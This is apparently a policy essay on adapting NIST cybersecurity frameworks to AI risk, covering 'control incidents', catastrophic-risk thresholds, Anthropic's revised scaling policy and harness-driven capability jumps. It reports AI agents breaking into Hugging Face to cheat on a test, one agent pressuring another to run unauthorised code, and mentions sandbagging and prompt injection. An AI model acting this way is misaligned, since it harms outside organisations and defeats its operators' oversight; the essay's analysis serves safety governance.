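An agent that breaks its operator's rules looks a lot like an insider threat, meaning an employee or contractor who does harm using access the organisation gave them. Companies have always had to worry about dishonest employees, so if the comparison holds, uninstructed action is not a new problem for security teams.

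Many of the usual safeguards carry over to AI agents. A company can give an agent access to only the accounts it needs, keep a record of what it does, and cancel its credentials when it is no longer in use, as it would for an accountant. The Mitiga executive makes this case in TechRadar, describing an agent as "an identity with credentials".

The usual organisational failures also occur with AI systems. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not appreciate what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. Similar failures occur in counterintelligence. In 1990 an FBI employee reported his suspicions about his brother-in-law, Robert Hanssen, who also worked for the bureau, but the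 FBI did not arrest Hanssen for spying until 2001.

The comparison with human insiders is weaker on motive. Insiders usually act out of greed, resentment or conviction, so an employer can check applicants for debts and criminal records, and can threaten thieves with dismissal or prison. None of this would have helped with agents that were trying to pass a test. But a developer, unlike an employer, can run a model through thousands of trials before giving it any access, and can retrain it if it misbehaves.

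The number of accomplices is a bigger problem. A company with 1,200 employees can assume that few of them would join a burglary and that somebody would probably call the police. More than half of the agents on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. Copies of one model tend to have the same inclinations, so requiring two agents to approve a risky action is a much weaker safeguard than requiring two people to approve it. The agents also influenced one another. OpenAI describes a case in which an agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

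NIST's guide to risk assessment would need some adjustment to cover this case. An assessor who listed the agents as an adversarial threat source could rate their capability very high, but would struggle to rate their intent, because the agents were only trying to get a better score. An assessor who listed them as an accidental source would not have to rate capability at all, even though their capability made the incident serious. The best solution is probably to use the adversarial scale and let "intent" include a willingness to break rules to complete a task. This adjustment keeps the guide usable, so the insider comparison can still serve as a starting point, provided that nobody relies on deterrence or on most of the staff being honest.

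The comparison may matter to ordinary companies as well as AI developers. In TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*, the Gartner analyst Craig Porter predicts that internal policy violations, rather than malicious attacks, will cause at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions. But his figure includes cases where employees share too much information with an AI system, so it is not an estimate of how often agents act without instructions.

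### The definition of a control incident

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These policies, controls and measures may be explicit or implicit, but their purpose must be to define the scope of the agent's task or to ensure human oversight. The definition applies whether or not the incident affects anyone outside the organisation. An occurrence that falls short of a control incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one is a "near-miss".

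The agencies compare their definition with the statutory definition of a cyber incident. A system or its information is the target of a cyber incident, whereas an AI system is the source of a control incident. One event can be both, and some events are neither:

| Event | Cyber incident? | Control incident? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A thief copies a model's weights | Yes | No, because no agent acted |
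| A criminal has a model write malware and uses it on a bank | Yes, at the bank | No, because the criminal gave the instruction |
| Hidden text on a web page makes an agent send private files to an attacker | Yes | No, because the attacker gave the instruction |
| Agents break into another company to cheat on a test | Yes | Yes |
| An agent makes a large payment that its operator had not authorised | Perhaps, if it broke a security or acceptable use policy | Yes |
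| The hospital's algorithm passes over sicker patients | No | No |

"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take the action. The agencies give two examples of what this excludes. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into material the agent will read, as in the web page example. The other is a backdoored model, which someone has deliberately built to misbehave in certain circumstances. The National Law Review explains the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

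The exclusion makes sense because the two kinds of incident need different responses. If an attacker prompted the action, the operator needs to find the attacker's instructions and block their source, and existing cybersecurity guidance covers attackers. If nobody prompted it, the operator needs to work out what in the model's training produced the behaviour and whether every other copy will do the same. The exclusion also makes the figures more informative, because a rise in control incidents should then mean that models are departing from their instructions more often, not that attackers are more active.

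The definition is harder to apply when agents instruct each other. The agent that received a six-minute deadline at Hugging Face was acting on an instruction, but the instruction came from another of OpenAI's agents. The definition covers "one or more" agents, and the other agent was neither the operator nor obviously an adversary, so the whole episode most naturally counts as uninstructed. It is unclear whether it would still count if the message had come from a different company's agent that was itself out of control.

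The exclusion can also be difficult to apply in time to be useful. BeyondTrust objects, in an article summarised by Lebanon24, that the agent's intent is usually unknown during an incident. Investigators have only an identity, its permissions and a record of what it did. BeyondTrust sells identity security, so it has a commercial reason to prefer this view, but the point is fair. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but could not tell whether a person was behind the attack.

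### What the definition offers victims

The Mitiga executive's main complaint in TechRadar is that the document overlooks victims. About half of the incidents he counted reached an outside party, including an Australian government health portal and a security vendor. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents, and none of those outside parties was doing either at the time. He also objects that it excludes prompt injection and backdoors.

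This criticism of the definition is only partly right. A control incident can have outside victims, and the agencies advise developers to notify them. A victim also needs a new concept less than a developer does. To the victim, the event is an intrusion, as the executive himself says, and the CSF and existing incident guidance cover how to respond to one. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack before it knew that OpenAI was involved.

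His argument about delay is stronger. According to his article, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm that one of its models had broken into three companies. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so a victim may not learn that it should investigate until the evidence is gone. Only the developer holds the agent's instructions and reasoning, so a victim cannot establish alone whether it suffered a control incident, an ordinary attack or a mix of the two.

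NIST has begun to consider separate guidance for incidents in which AI is the "object" and those in which it is the "subject", a distinction Raunak and Cihon drew at a May 2026 workshop summarised in NIST's Internal Report 8621. Under the proposal, MeriTalk reports, an update of SP 800-61, NIST's main guide to incident response, would include a Part A on cybersecurity incidents and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST has set no deadlines.

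NIST warns in the report that response procedures designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. The workshop's participants explained that agents may act faster than people can respond, and that an AI system may behave differently when an investigator tries to reproduce what it did. Neither problem requires NIST to abandon the layout of its cybersecurity guidance. The October document on control incidents groups its practices into preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and refers to specific CSF outcomes throughout.

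Dividing the guidance makes sense for its writers, because attacks on AI systems and harmful behaviour by those systems have different causes, but it will be less convenient for its users. Theft of a model belongs in Part A, and a customer's misuse of one belongs in Part B. But in July 2026 OpenAI would have needed both parts at once, because its own agents had compromised its infrastructure. It opened a security incident on 5 July but did not uncover the agents' wider activity until about two weeks later, so at first it would not have known that it needed Part B.

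## Losses that cannot be recovered and that fall on outsiders

Hugging Face contained the attack by OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI could study what went wrong, so both companies learned from it. A framework that each organisation applies to itself works best when incidents end like this. It assumes that an organisation can survive its losses and learn from them, and that whoever chooses how much risk to take will bear much of the loss if they choose badly. If an AI model helped a terrorist start a pandemic, any lesson would come too late for most of the victims, and hardly any of them would have had a say in the developer's decisions.

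### How the CSF relies on recovery

The outcomes in the Recover function of NIST's CSF include carrying out the recovery plan (RC.RP-01), checking that backups are sound before using them (RC.RP-03), and declaring the recovery over once set criteria are met (RC.RP-06). An organisation can achieve these only if there is still something to restore and people are left to do the work.

The lessons then go into a category called Improvement. Under ID.IM-03, an organisation looks for ways to improve how it carries out its ordinary procedures, and under ID.IM-04 it keeps improving its plans for incidents. NIST describes four tiers of rigour, and an organisation in the highest tier adapts its practices using "lessons learned and predictive indicators". A company that suffers a ransomware attack this year should therefore be harder to attack next year.

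Security teams can learn without waiting for a disaster. ID.IM-01 and ID.IM-02 in the NIST Cybersecurity Framework cover improvements from evaluations, tests and exercises. For example, a hospital can practise restoring its records when it is not busy.

Some cyber losses are also permanent. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken records on 21.5 million people, including about 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. The agency could repair its computers, but it could not make the records secret again or replace anyone's fingerprints. The CSF can tolerate such losses because the organisation, and the society around it, can usually carry on and do better next time.

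### When learning from accidents comes too late

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that some harms from advanced AI would not allow this. They assessed the safety frameworks of twelve developers for SaferAI, a research group. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Traditional high-risk industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents.
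2. This works only if people can survive an accident, find its cause and fix it before the next one.
3. Some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, such as an AI-enabled biological weapon or a loss of control over autonomous systems.
4. Therefore AI developers need to find and control these risks before the first accident.

The third step is the most open to dispute. A pandemic would eventually end, and governments would learn from it, as they did from COVID-19, though only after terrible losses. Losing control of AI systems that nobody could ever switch off would be a clearer example of irreversible harm, but it has never happened, so the case for taking it seriously rests on theory and much smaller incidents.

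Those smaller incidents are a reason to doubt the second step too, because developers may be able to learn about a catastrophe from minor accidents that resemble it. Nobody died when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI learned that hundreds of agents might join an attack. This is also a good reason for US agencies to count near-misses as well as control incidents.

Near-misses and tests are less informative, however, if an AI system can hide what it can do. A backup works the same way in a drill as in an emergency, but a model might deliberately do badly on a test of its dangerous abilities ("sandbagging"). Stelling and colleagues list this, competition between developers, and how fast capabilities improve as further reasons why learning by trial and error may not be enough.

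Developers' written plans are weakest on looking for previously unknown risks, where foresight matters most. Most of the twelve frameworks scored near zero on commitments to do this, and the median overall score was 18%. These scores measure what companies promise in writing, which may differ from what they do. The benchmark comes partly from aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field.

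NIST's AI RMF depends less on recovery than the CSF does. It has no Recover function, although MANAGE 2.3 covers responding to and recovering from a previously unknown risk. The framework also calls for development to stop safely when catastrophic risks are present, which is appropriate for a harm that nobody could undo. But the developer decides whether such a risk is present, and if the developer is wrong, the harm may fall on others.

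### Who chooses the risk and who bears it

Under CSF outcome GV.RM-02, an organisation sets its own risk appetite and tolerance. This is sensible when a shop decides to spend little on protecting its stock records, because the shop itself will have to recount the stock if it loses them. The CSF also includes outcomes about outsiders. GV.OC-02 covers understanding and considering the needs of external stakeholders, and GV.OC-04 covers knowing which services they depend on. But a company that understands exactly how much its customers would lose may still not have to pay for their losses.

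The AI RMF prescribes no risk tolerance either. Under NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), organisations should follow any tolerance established by law, their sector or their profession, and otherwise define a reasonable one themselves. NIST concedes that the framework may not be ready to use where nobody can yet settle a tolerance. It also notes that residual risk, the risk left after an organisation applies its safeguards, directly affects users and communities.

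The problem is worst when a company could cause more damage than it could ever pay for. Suppose that a developer has assets of $10 billion, and that its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage:

Expected damage to everyone: 1/1,000 × $1,000 billion = $1 billion a year

Expected loss to the developer: 1/1,000 × $10 billion = $10 million a year

Suppose that a safeguard would halve the chance of disaster and cost $100 million a year. On average, it would save everyone combined $500 million a year, but the developer only $5 million. A developer that cared only about its own money would not buy it. Economists call a cost that falls on people other than those who make the decision an externality. The prospect of a court ordering full compensation after the disaster would not change the developer's calculation, because the developer cannot lose more than it has.

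Real executives have other motives, including their consciences, their reputations and a wish not to die in a pandemic themselves, so the example understates how much a developer would spend. It also assumes that the developer knows the odds, but people rarely know the odds of a disaster that has never happened.

A written tolerance would at least let outsiders see what risk a developer had accepted on their behalf. Stelling and colleagues think it should include both a probability and a severity. All twelve developers scored below 25% on this, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

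### Anthropic's change of policy

Competition can also change how much risk a developer accepts, even if the developer thinks the danger is as great as before. Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, it replaced this promise with one that depends partly on what its competitors do.

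Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the safeguards that the company plans to adopt regardless of what others do from a more ambitious list that it recommends to the whole industry. It does not commit to following the second list alone. An appendix sets out what it will do in three situations:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
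- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do as well, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these commitments requires a delay when several competitors with weak safeguards are close behind, which is probably the most dangerous situation. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still includes the appendix.

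The company's main reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

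Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons in its announcement. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. The political climate had become hostile to regulation. And some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a research organisation, considers the level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

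The argument about competitors has some force when the danger is misuse. Suppose five companies sell models that would each give a terrorist the same help. If one company withdraws its model, the terrorist can use another, so each company can truthfully say that it adds almost nothing to the risk. Yet together the five companies create the whole risk, and they could remove it by all withdrawing their models. The problem is structural, as it is with chatbots that compete to be agreeable.

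The same argument is much weaker for accidents. A competitor's carelessness doesn't make Anthropic's own agents less likely to break into somebody's servers, so restraining those agents does reduce the total risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in continuing, and every competitor could give the same excuse. Stelling and colleagues had warned two months earlier that developers who measure risk relative to one another could weaken their standards together.

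Anthropic has taken some precautions against this. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If that comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. These rules should make a change in tolerance easier to notice, but Anthropic still decides how much risk to accept.

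### Catastrophic cyber risk and NotPetya

The US government was thinking about catastrophe before NIST wrote the CSF. The Federal Register's *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2013) records that President Obama issued Executive Order 13636 in February 2013 after repeated intrusions into critical infrastructure. The order led to the CSF, which was officially titled the "Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity" until version 2.0.

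Section 9 of the order, as the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces it, gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 150 days to identify infrastructure where a cyber incident could reasonably have "catastrophic regional or national effects" on public health or safety, economic security or national security. The CSF was voluntary, but officials made their own list of the infrastructure where society had most to lose, rather than leaving each power company to decide whether its failure would be a national disaster.

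The NotPetya attack of June 2017 shows how far cyber losses can spread. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, call it the most damaging cyberattack up to that time. Russian military intelligence aimed it at Ukraine and got in through an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used to report their taxes. NotPetya then spread between computers without human help. It used EternalBlue, an exploit stolen from the NSA, on machines without Microsoft's patch, and used passwords from those machines to reach patched ones.

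NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their files by paying, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. About 80% of the affected systems were in Ukraine, according to CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in a guide to international cyber law. The malware also reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. Fortune (2018) reported that it infected computers in Russia too, which the Russian government cited when it denied responsibility. The White House called the attack "reckless", according to Insurance Journal (2018).

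Estimates of NotPetya's cost vary because they count different losses. The White House estimated $10 billion in total, according to a list of damages on Zinio, a digital newsstand. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an early count of $1.2 billion, which included only companies that had reported losses. Crosignani and colleagues identified eight listed companies that NotPetya hit directly, with reported costs totaling about $1.8 billion. They estimated that those companies' customers lost a further $7.3 billion, about four times as much. *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023), the peer-reviewed version, has the same ratio.

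The assumption that losses are recoverable held up quite well. Maersk, a Danish shipping company, reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and its volume fell by only 20% because staff did much of the work by hand. Maersk was also lucky. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported that the only intact copy of a crucial network directory survived because a power cut had knocked its server in Ghana offline. None of the eight companies lost more than 2% of its assets. Their customers drew on savings and bank credit, and maintained their investment and employment. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on those customers' own customers, so the losses died out as they spread.

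The assumption that whoever chooses the risk bears the loss was much less accurate. A company that decided its defences were good enough was also deciding for its customers, who lost far more in total. For example, the drug maker Merck could not supply vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The companies that NotPetya hit eventually bore some of this cost, because their customers were more likely to switch to other suppliers. This gives a supplier a reason to care about losses that it doesn't directly bear. But people who catch a disease that an AI model helped to create can't put the same pressure on the developer, because they have no contract to cancel.

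NotPetya therefore shows that cyberattacks can harm outsiders too, but it also suggests that even a very bad cyberattack has so far left nearly everyone able to recover. That might not be true of an attack that shut down a country's electricity for months, which is the kind of case Obama's order was meant for.

### Legal definitions of catastrophe

Governments can take part of the choice away from developers by deciding which harms are serious enough to need special treatment. Their definitions differ widely:

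| Source | Which harms count |
| --- | --- |
| Executive Order 13636 (2013) | Catastrophic regional or national effects on public health or safety, economic security or national security |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or damage above $1 billion, in one incident |
| The EU's AI Act (2024) | A significant impact on the EU market, through a model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, rights or society, that can spread at scale |
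| Anthropic's policy (2026) | The most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems |

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), has the most exact definition. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to harm on this scale. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the harm must come from one incident. Ten separate attacks that each killed ten people would fall below the threshold, even if the same model contributed to all of them.

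SB 53's victim threshold was a political choice. An earlier California State Assembly committee analysis put it at 100, while a later Assembly analysis gave the final figure of 50. The monetary threshold is low compared with the cost of large cyberattacks. NotPetya's total cost was about ten times as high, although much of that was lost business and Goodwin describes the threshold as a test of property damage. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for much worse events and handles SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents.

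The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This list is more flexible than California's threshold and includes manipulation, which could do great damage without killing 50 people at once. But because the code gives no number of deaths or sum of money, two companies could more easily disagree about whether a particular harm was big enough to count.

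California and the EU set how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but neither sets how probable it may be before a developer has to stop. Developers still largely choose that probability themselves. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it, a thousandth of the $1 billion in damage at which the law's definition of catastrophic risk begins. Under the EU code, a signatory must give its framework to the EU's AI Office and proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable by criteria it has defined.

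### What the disagreement about likelihood changes

People disagree greatly about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and the available tests do not resolve the disagreement. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low. But passing these tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high. The company supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. NIST notes that being unable to measure a risk properly does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

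This disagreement affects how much to spend on safeguards. In the earlier example, a safeguard that cost $100 million a year saved $500 million because the chance of disaster was 1 in 1,000. If the chance were 1 in 1,000,000, the same safeguard would save only $500,000 and wouldn't be worth the money. Someone who thinks catastrophe is extremely unlikely can therefore reasonably oppose an expensive safeguard or a long pause that someone who thinks it more likely would support.

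The share of a loss that falls on outsiders doesn't depend on the loss's probability. The developer with $10 billion of assets would bear 1% of a $1 trillion loss whether the chance was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, so its own finances would be an equally poor guide to how careful it should be. A recovery plan for its computers wouldn't help the victims either. For harms of this kind, most of a framework's safeguards need to work before the event, and somebody other than the developer needs to help set the risk tolerance.

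A new regulator would be expensive and might delay useful products, so it would not be worth creating if the probability of catastrophe were small enough. But that does not show that a developer's own tolerance for risk is adequate. In cybersecurity, the government never relied on companies' own tolerance alone where it thought a failure could be catastrophic. An AI framework that copies the CSF's voluntary outcomes without any public decision about tolerable risk therefore follows only part of the cybersecurity precedent.

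## Capabilities that change faster than assessments

A risk tolerance is of little use without a current assessment of the risk to compare it with. Another objection to the cybersecurity precedent is that AI assessments go out of date too quickly to allow this comparison. A security team can list its computers in January and expect the list to be roughly right in June, but an AI developer that tests a model in January may have replaced it by then, or may find that customers have got it to do things it never did in the tests.

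### Assessment from an inventory

Many security assessments start with a list of what the organisation has. In NIST's *Special Publication 800-30*, this is the "asset/impact-oriented" approach, though assessors can also start from threats or from vulnerabilities. A hotel might go through these steps:

1. It lists its assets, such as the booking system, the computers at reception and the electronic door locks.
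2. It rates the threats to each asset and the asset's vulnerabilities. For the booking system, the assessor considers how likely thieves are to want the guests' card numbers, whether the software has known weaknesses, and how much harm a theft would do.
3. It chooses controls, such as a second login step for staff.
4. It reviews the assessment on a schedule, perhaps once a year.

The schedule makes sense only if a listed asset's risk stays roughly the same until someone changes the asset. If the booking system hasn't changed between January and June, the hotel assumes that January's rating still applies.

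NIST doesn't rely entirely on this assumption. An assessor rates likelihood over a stated period, such as the next six months, and the organisation decides how long the results remain usable. An assessment that supports a decision about one control may be relevant only until the next release of the product that provides that control. The last step in NIST's process is to keep monitoring the risk factors and update the assessment when they change.

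Critics therefore need to show that AI changes in ways this kind of maintenance would miss, not just that it changes quickly. The risk can change because a new model replaces the old one, or because somebody gives the same model better tools or discovers an ability it already had.

### When a new model replaces the old one

An AI company may withdraw a model within months of releasing it. OpenAI made GPT-4.5 available to developers on 27 February 2025 and withdrew it on 14 July, 137 days later. This is an extreme case, because OpenAI had described the model as a preview, but a customer with a yearly review could have adopted GPT-4.5 and lost it between two reviews.

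Successive models can also differ greatly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported scores of 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra under the foundation's standard conditions. Puzzle games are poor evidence of what a model could do for a terrorist, but OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings also rose quickly, with about seven months between its first launch of a model rated "High" and its first model rated "Critical".

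NIST's frameworks change much more slowly than AI models do. NIST issued the CSF in February 2014, version 1.1 in April 2018 and version 2.0 in February 2024. It released the AI RMF on 26 January 2023 and was still working on the first revision in October 2026. The gap between CSF 1.1 and CSF 2.0 was more than fifteen times as long as the period when GPT-4.5 was available to developers.

That comparison is a weaker criticism of the frameworks than it seems, because neither one lists specific models. MAP 5.1, which covers the likelihood and size of a system's impacts, applies to GPT-6 Astra as well as it did to the models of 2023. NIST also intends the AI RMF to be a "living document", and in July 2024 it published a separate profile on generative AI without rewriting the core. A company can therefore use an old framework, but it needs an up-to-date assessment whichever framework it uses.

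Announcements of a new leading model also make it seem that most organisations have more to reassess than they do. An insurer that processes claims with an older model still runs that model when a rival developer takes the lead, so its inventory has not changed. But if criminals can use the new model, the insurer's assessor may have to raise the criminals' capability rating in its list of threats, even if the insurer uses no AI.

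Replacement is the easiest of these changes to manage because it happens at a definite time. The CSF already covers it under ID.RA-07, on managing changes and assessing their risks. The main difficulty is that a developer can update a model without changing its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, so customers may not know they have a reason to reassess it.

### When the same model gets better equipment

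A model works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both sets of results together. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and to condense the earlier part of a long conversation ("compaction").

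The best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. These came from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much computing the model does before it acts. ARC Prize also gives the results for each setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
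| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised the score by about 36 percentage points. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum, although low effort did worse than none. More reasoning effort made hardly any difference with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The adapter run was also cheaper at maximum effort, costing $17,332 compared with $26,098 for the Standard harness.

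OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. After every move in a game, ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction. Sol's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra makes the result easier to believe.

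Neither harness is the single correct measure of Astra. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers on equal terms, and believes that a future system with fully general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. OpenAI replies that its customers get retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. OpenAI's argument is stronger for risk assessment, because a test may understate what a product can do if the product has a better memory than the version tested.

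Confusion about harnesses can also mislead an assessor about where an improvement came from. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Many people instead compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which came from a different harness, and TNW admits that its own coverage did so. Much of the apparent gain came from the new model, and the rest came from software that OpenAI could have put around the old one.

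People outside the developer can build harnesses too. When ARC Prize put Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it run its own code, Astra wrote tools for each game. For a maze with guards, these included separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly uses feedback to improve its solution to one task, as the defining theme of the 2025 competition. Some entrants built these loops as software on top of commercial AI systems, so they did not need to retrain the model or ask its developer to change it.

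An inventory that lists only "GPT-6 Astra" is therefore incomplete. The assessor also needs to record the harness, tools, permissions and computing budget. Security teams already record how each computer is set up as well as its make. But the developer of a widely available model cannot list every harness its customers will build. As Stelling and colleagues write, a better harness can require new safeguards even when the model's own capabilities stay the same.

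### Abilities that people discover after release

Sometimes people discover a new ability in a model when neither the model nor the software around it has changed. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports an early example. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems raised the accuracy of a model that OpenAI already offered to customers from 17.7% to 78.7%. An assessor who had tested the model with plain questions would have recorded that it was bad at arithmetic, even though users could get much better results by adding that sentence.

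Tests before release can also miss behaviour because it is rare. Suppose that a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million. A developer that tries 10,000 requests has only about a 1% chance of seeing it:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

If customers then send 100 million similar requests a day, the model will give about 100 dangerous answers a day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to close this gap in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They estimated how likely each request in a small sample was to produce a particular bad behaviour, then used the highest of those probabilities to predict what would happen over many more requests. The forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many requests as the researchers had tested. A developer could use this method to estimate whether a model that looked safe in a trial would still look safe with millions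 of users, but only for behaviours the developer had specified in advance.

### Sudden abilities and unforeseen ones

NIST lists emergent properties among the ways AI differs from other software, and the word "emergent" has caused a long dispute. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that such an ability could not have been predicted simply by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, small versions of GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, but performance rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters.

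Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the way researchers marked the tests. Suppose that an answer has ten digits and that a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. If the researcher gives credit only for a perfect answer, the score is p multiplied by itself ten times:

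| Accuracy on each digit | Share of answers entirely right |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily in the left-hand column, but someone who looked only at the right-hand column would think it had suddenly learned arithmetic. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in one large collection of tests occurred under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

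This explains many jumps well, but it is less reassuring for risk assessors than people sometimes suppose. A person who wants to use a ten-digit code needs all ten digits, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. More importantly, a change upsets an assessment only if it is unforeseen, and a sudden change can sometimes be foreseen. An assessor who knows the accuracy on each digit and how fast it is rising can work out roughly when the model will start to get whole answers right. An ability can also improve smoothly for a year without anyone noticing, because nobody thought to test for it.

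Later work suggests forecasting remains unreliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho's *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reviewed attempts to predict how models would do on practical tasks from how well they had learned to predict text. The results closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, particularly for models whose capabilities depend on prompts, tools and the systems around them.

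Before ARC Prize released its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, it expected that AI systems might eventually solve the games but would need many more moves than people. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize discovered its mistake quickly because it had thought carefully about this ability and built a test to measure it. A developer is in a worse position with an ability it has never thought to measure.

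Stelling and colleagues recommend that developers leave a safety margin by tightening safeguards before a model reaches a dangerous level, in case its next improvement is larger than expected. A margin helps when a developer measures the right ability and underestimates its growth, but not when the developer isn't measuring that ability at all.

### Unknown flaws and weekly patches

The assets that cybersecurity protects have never been as stable as this objection assumes. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a serious flaw that had existed since 2013 in Log4j, a free component that many programs used to record their activity. An organisation could have run the same software on the same computers for years and then learned that attackers could take control of them.

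People published around 40,000 new software vulnerabilities in 2024, and security teams install patches every week. In cybersecurity, as in AI, the risk from a listed asset can therefore change even when nobody changes the asset. Organisations cope because they have ways of finding out when this happens.

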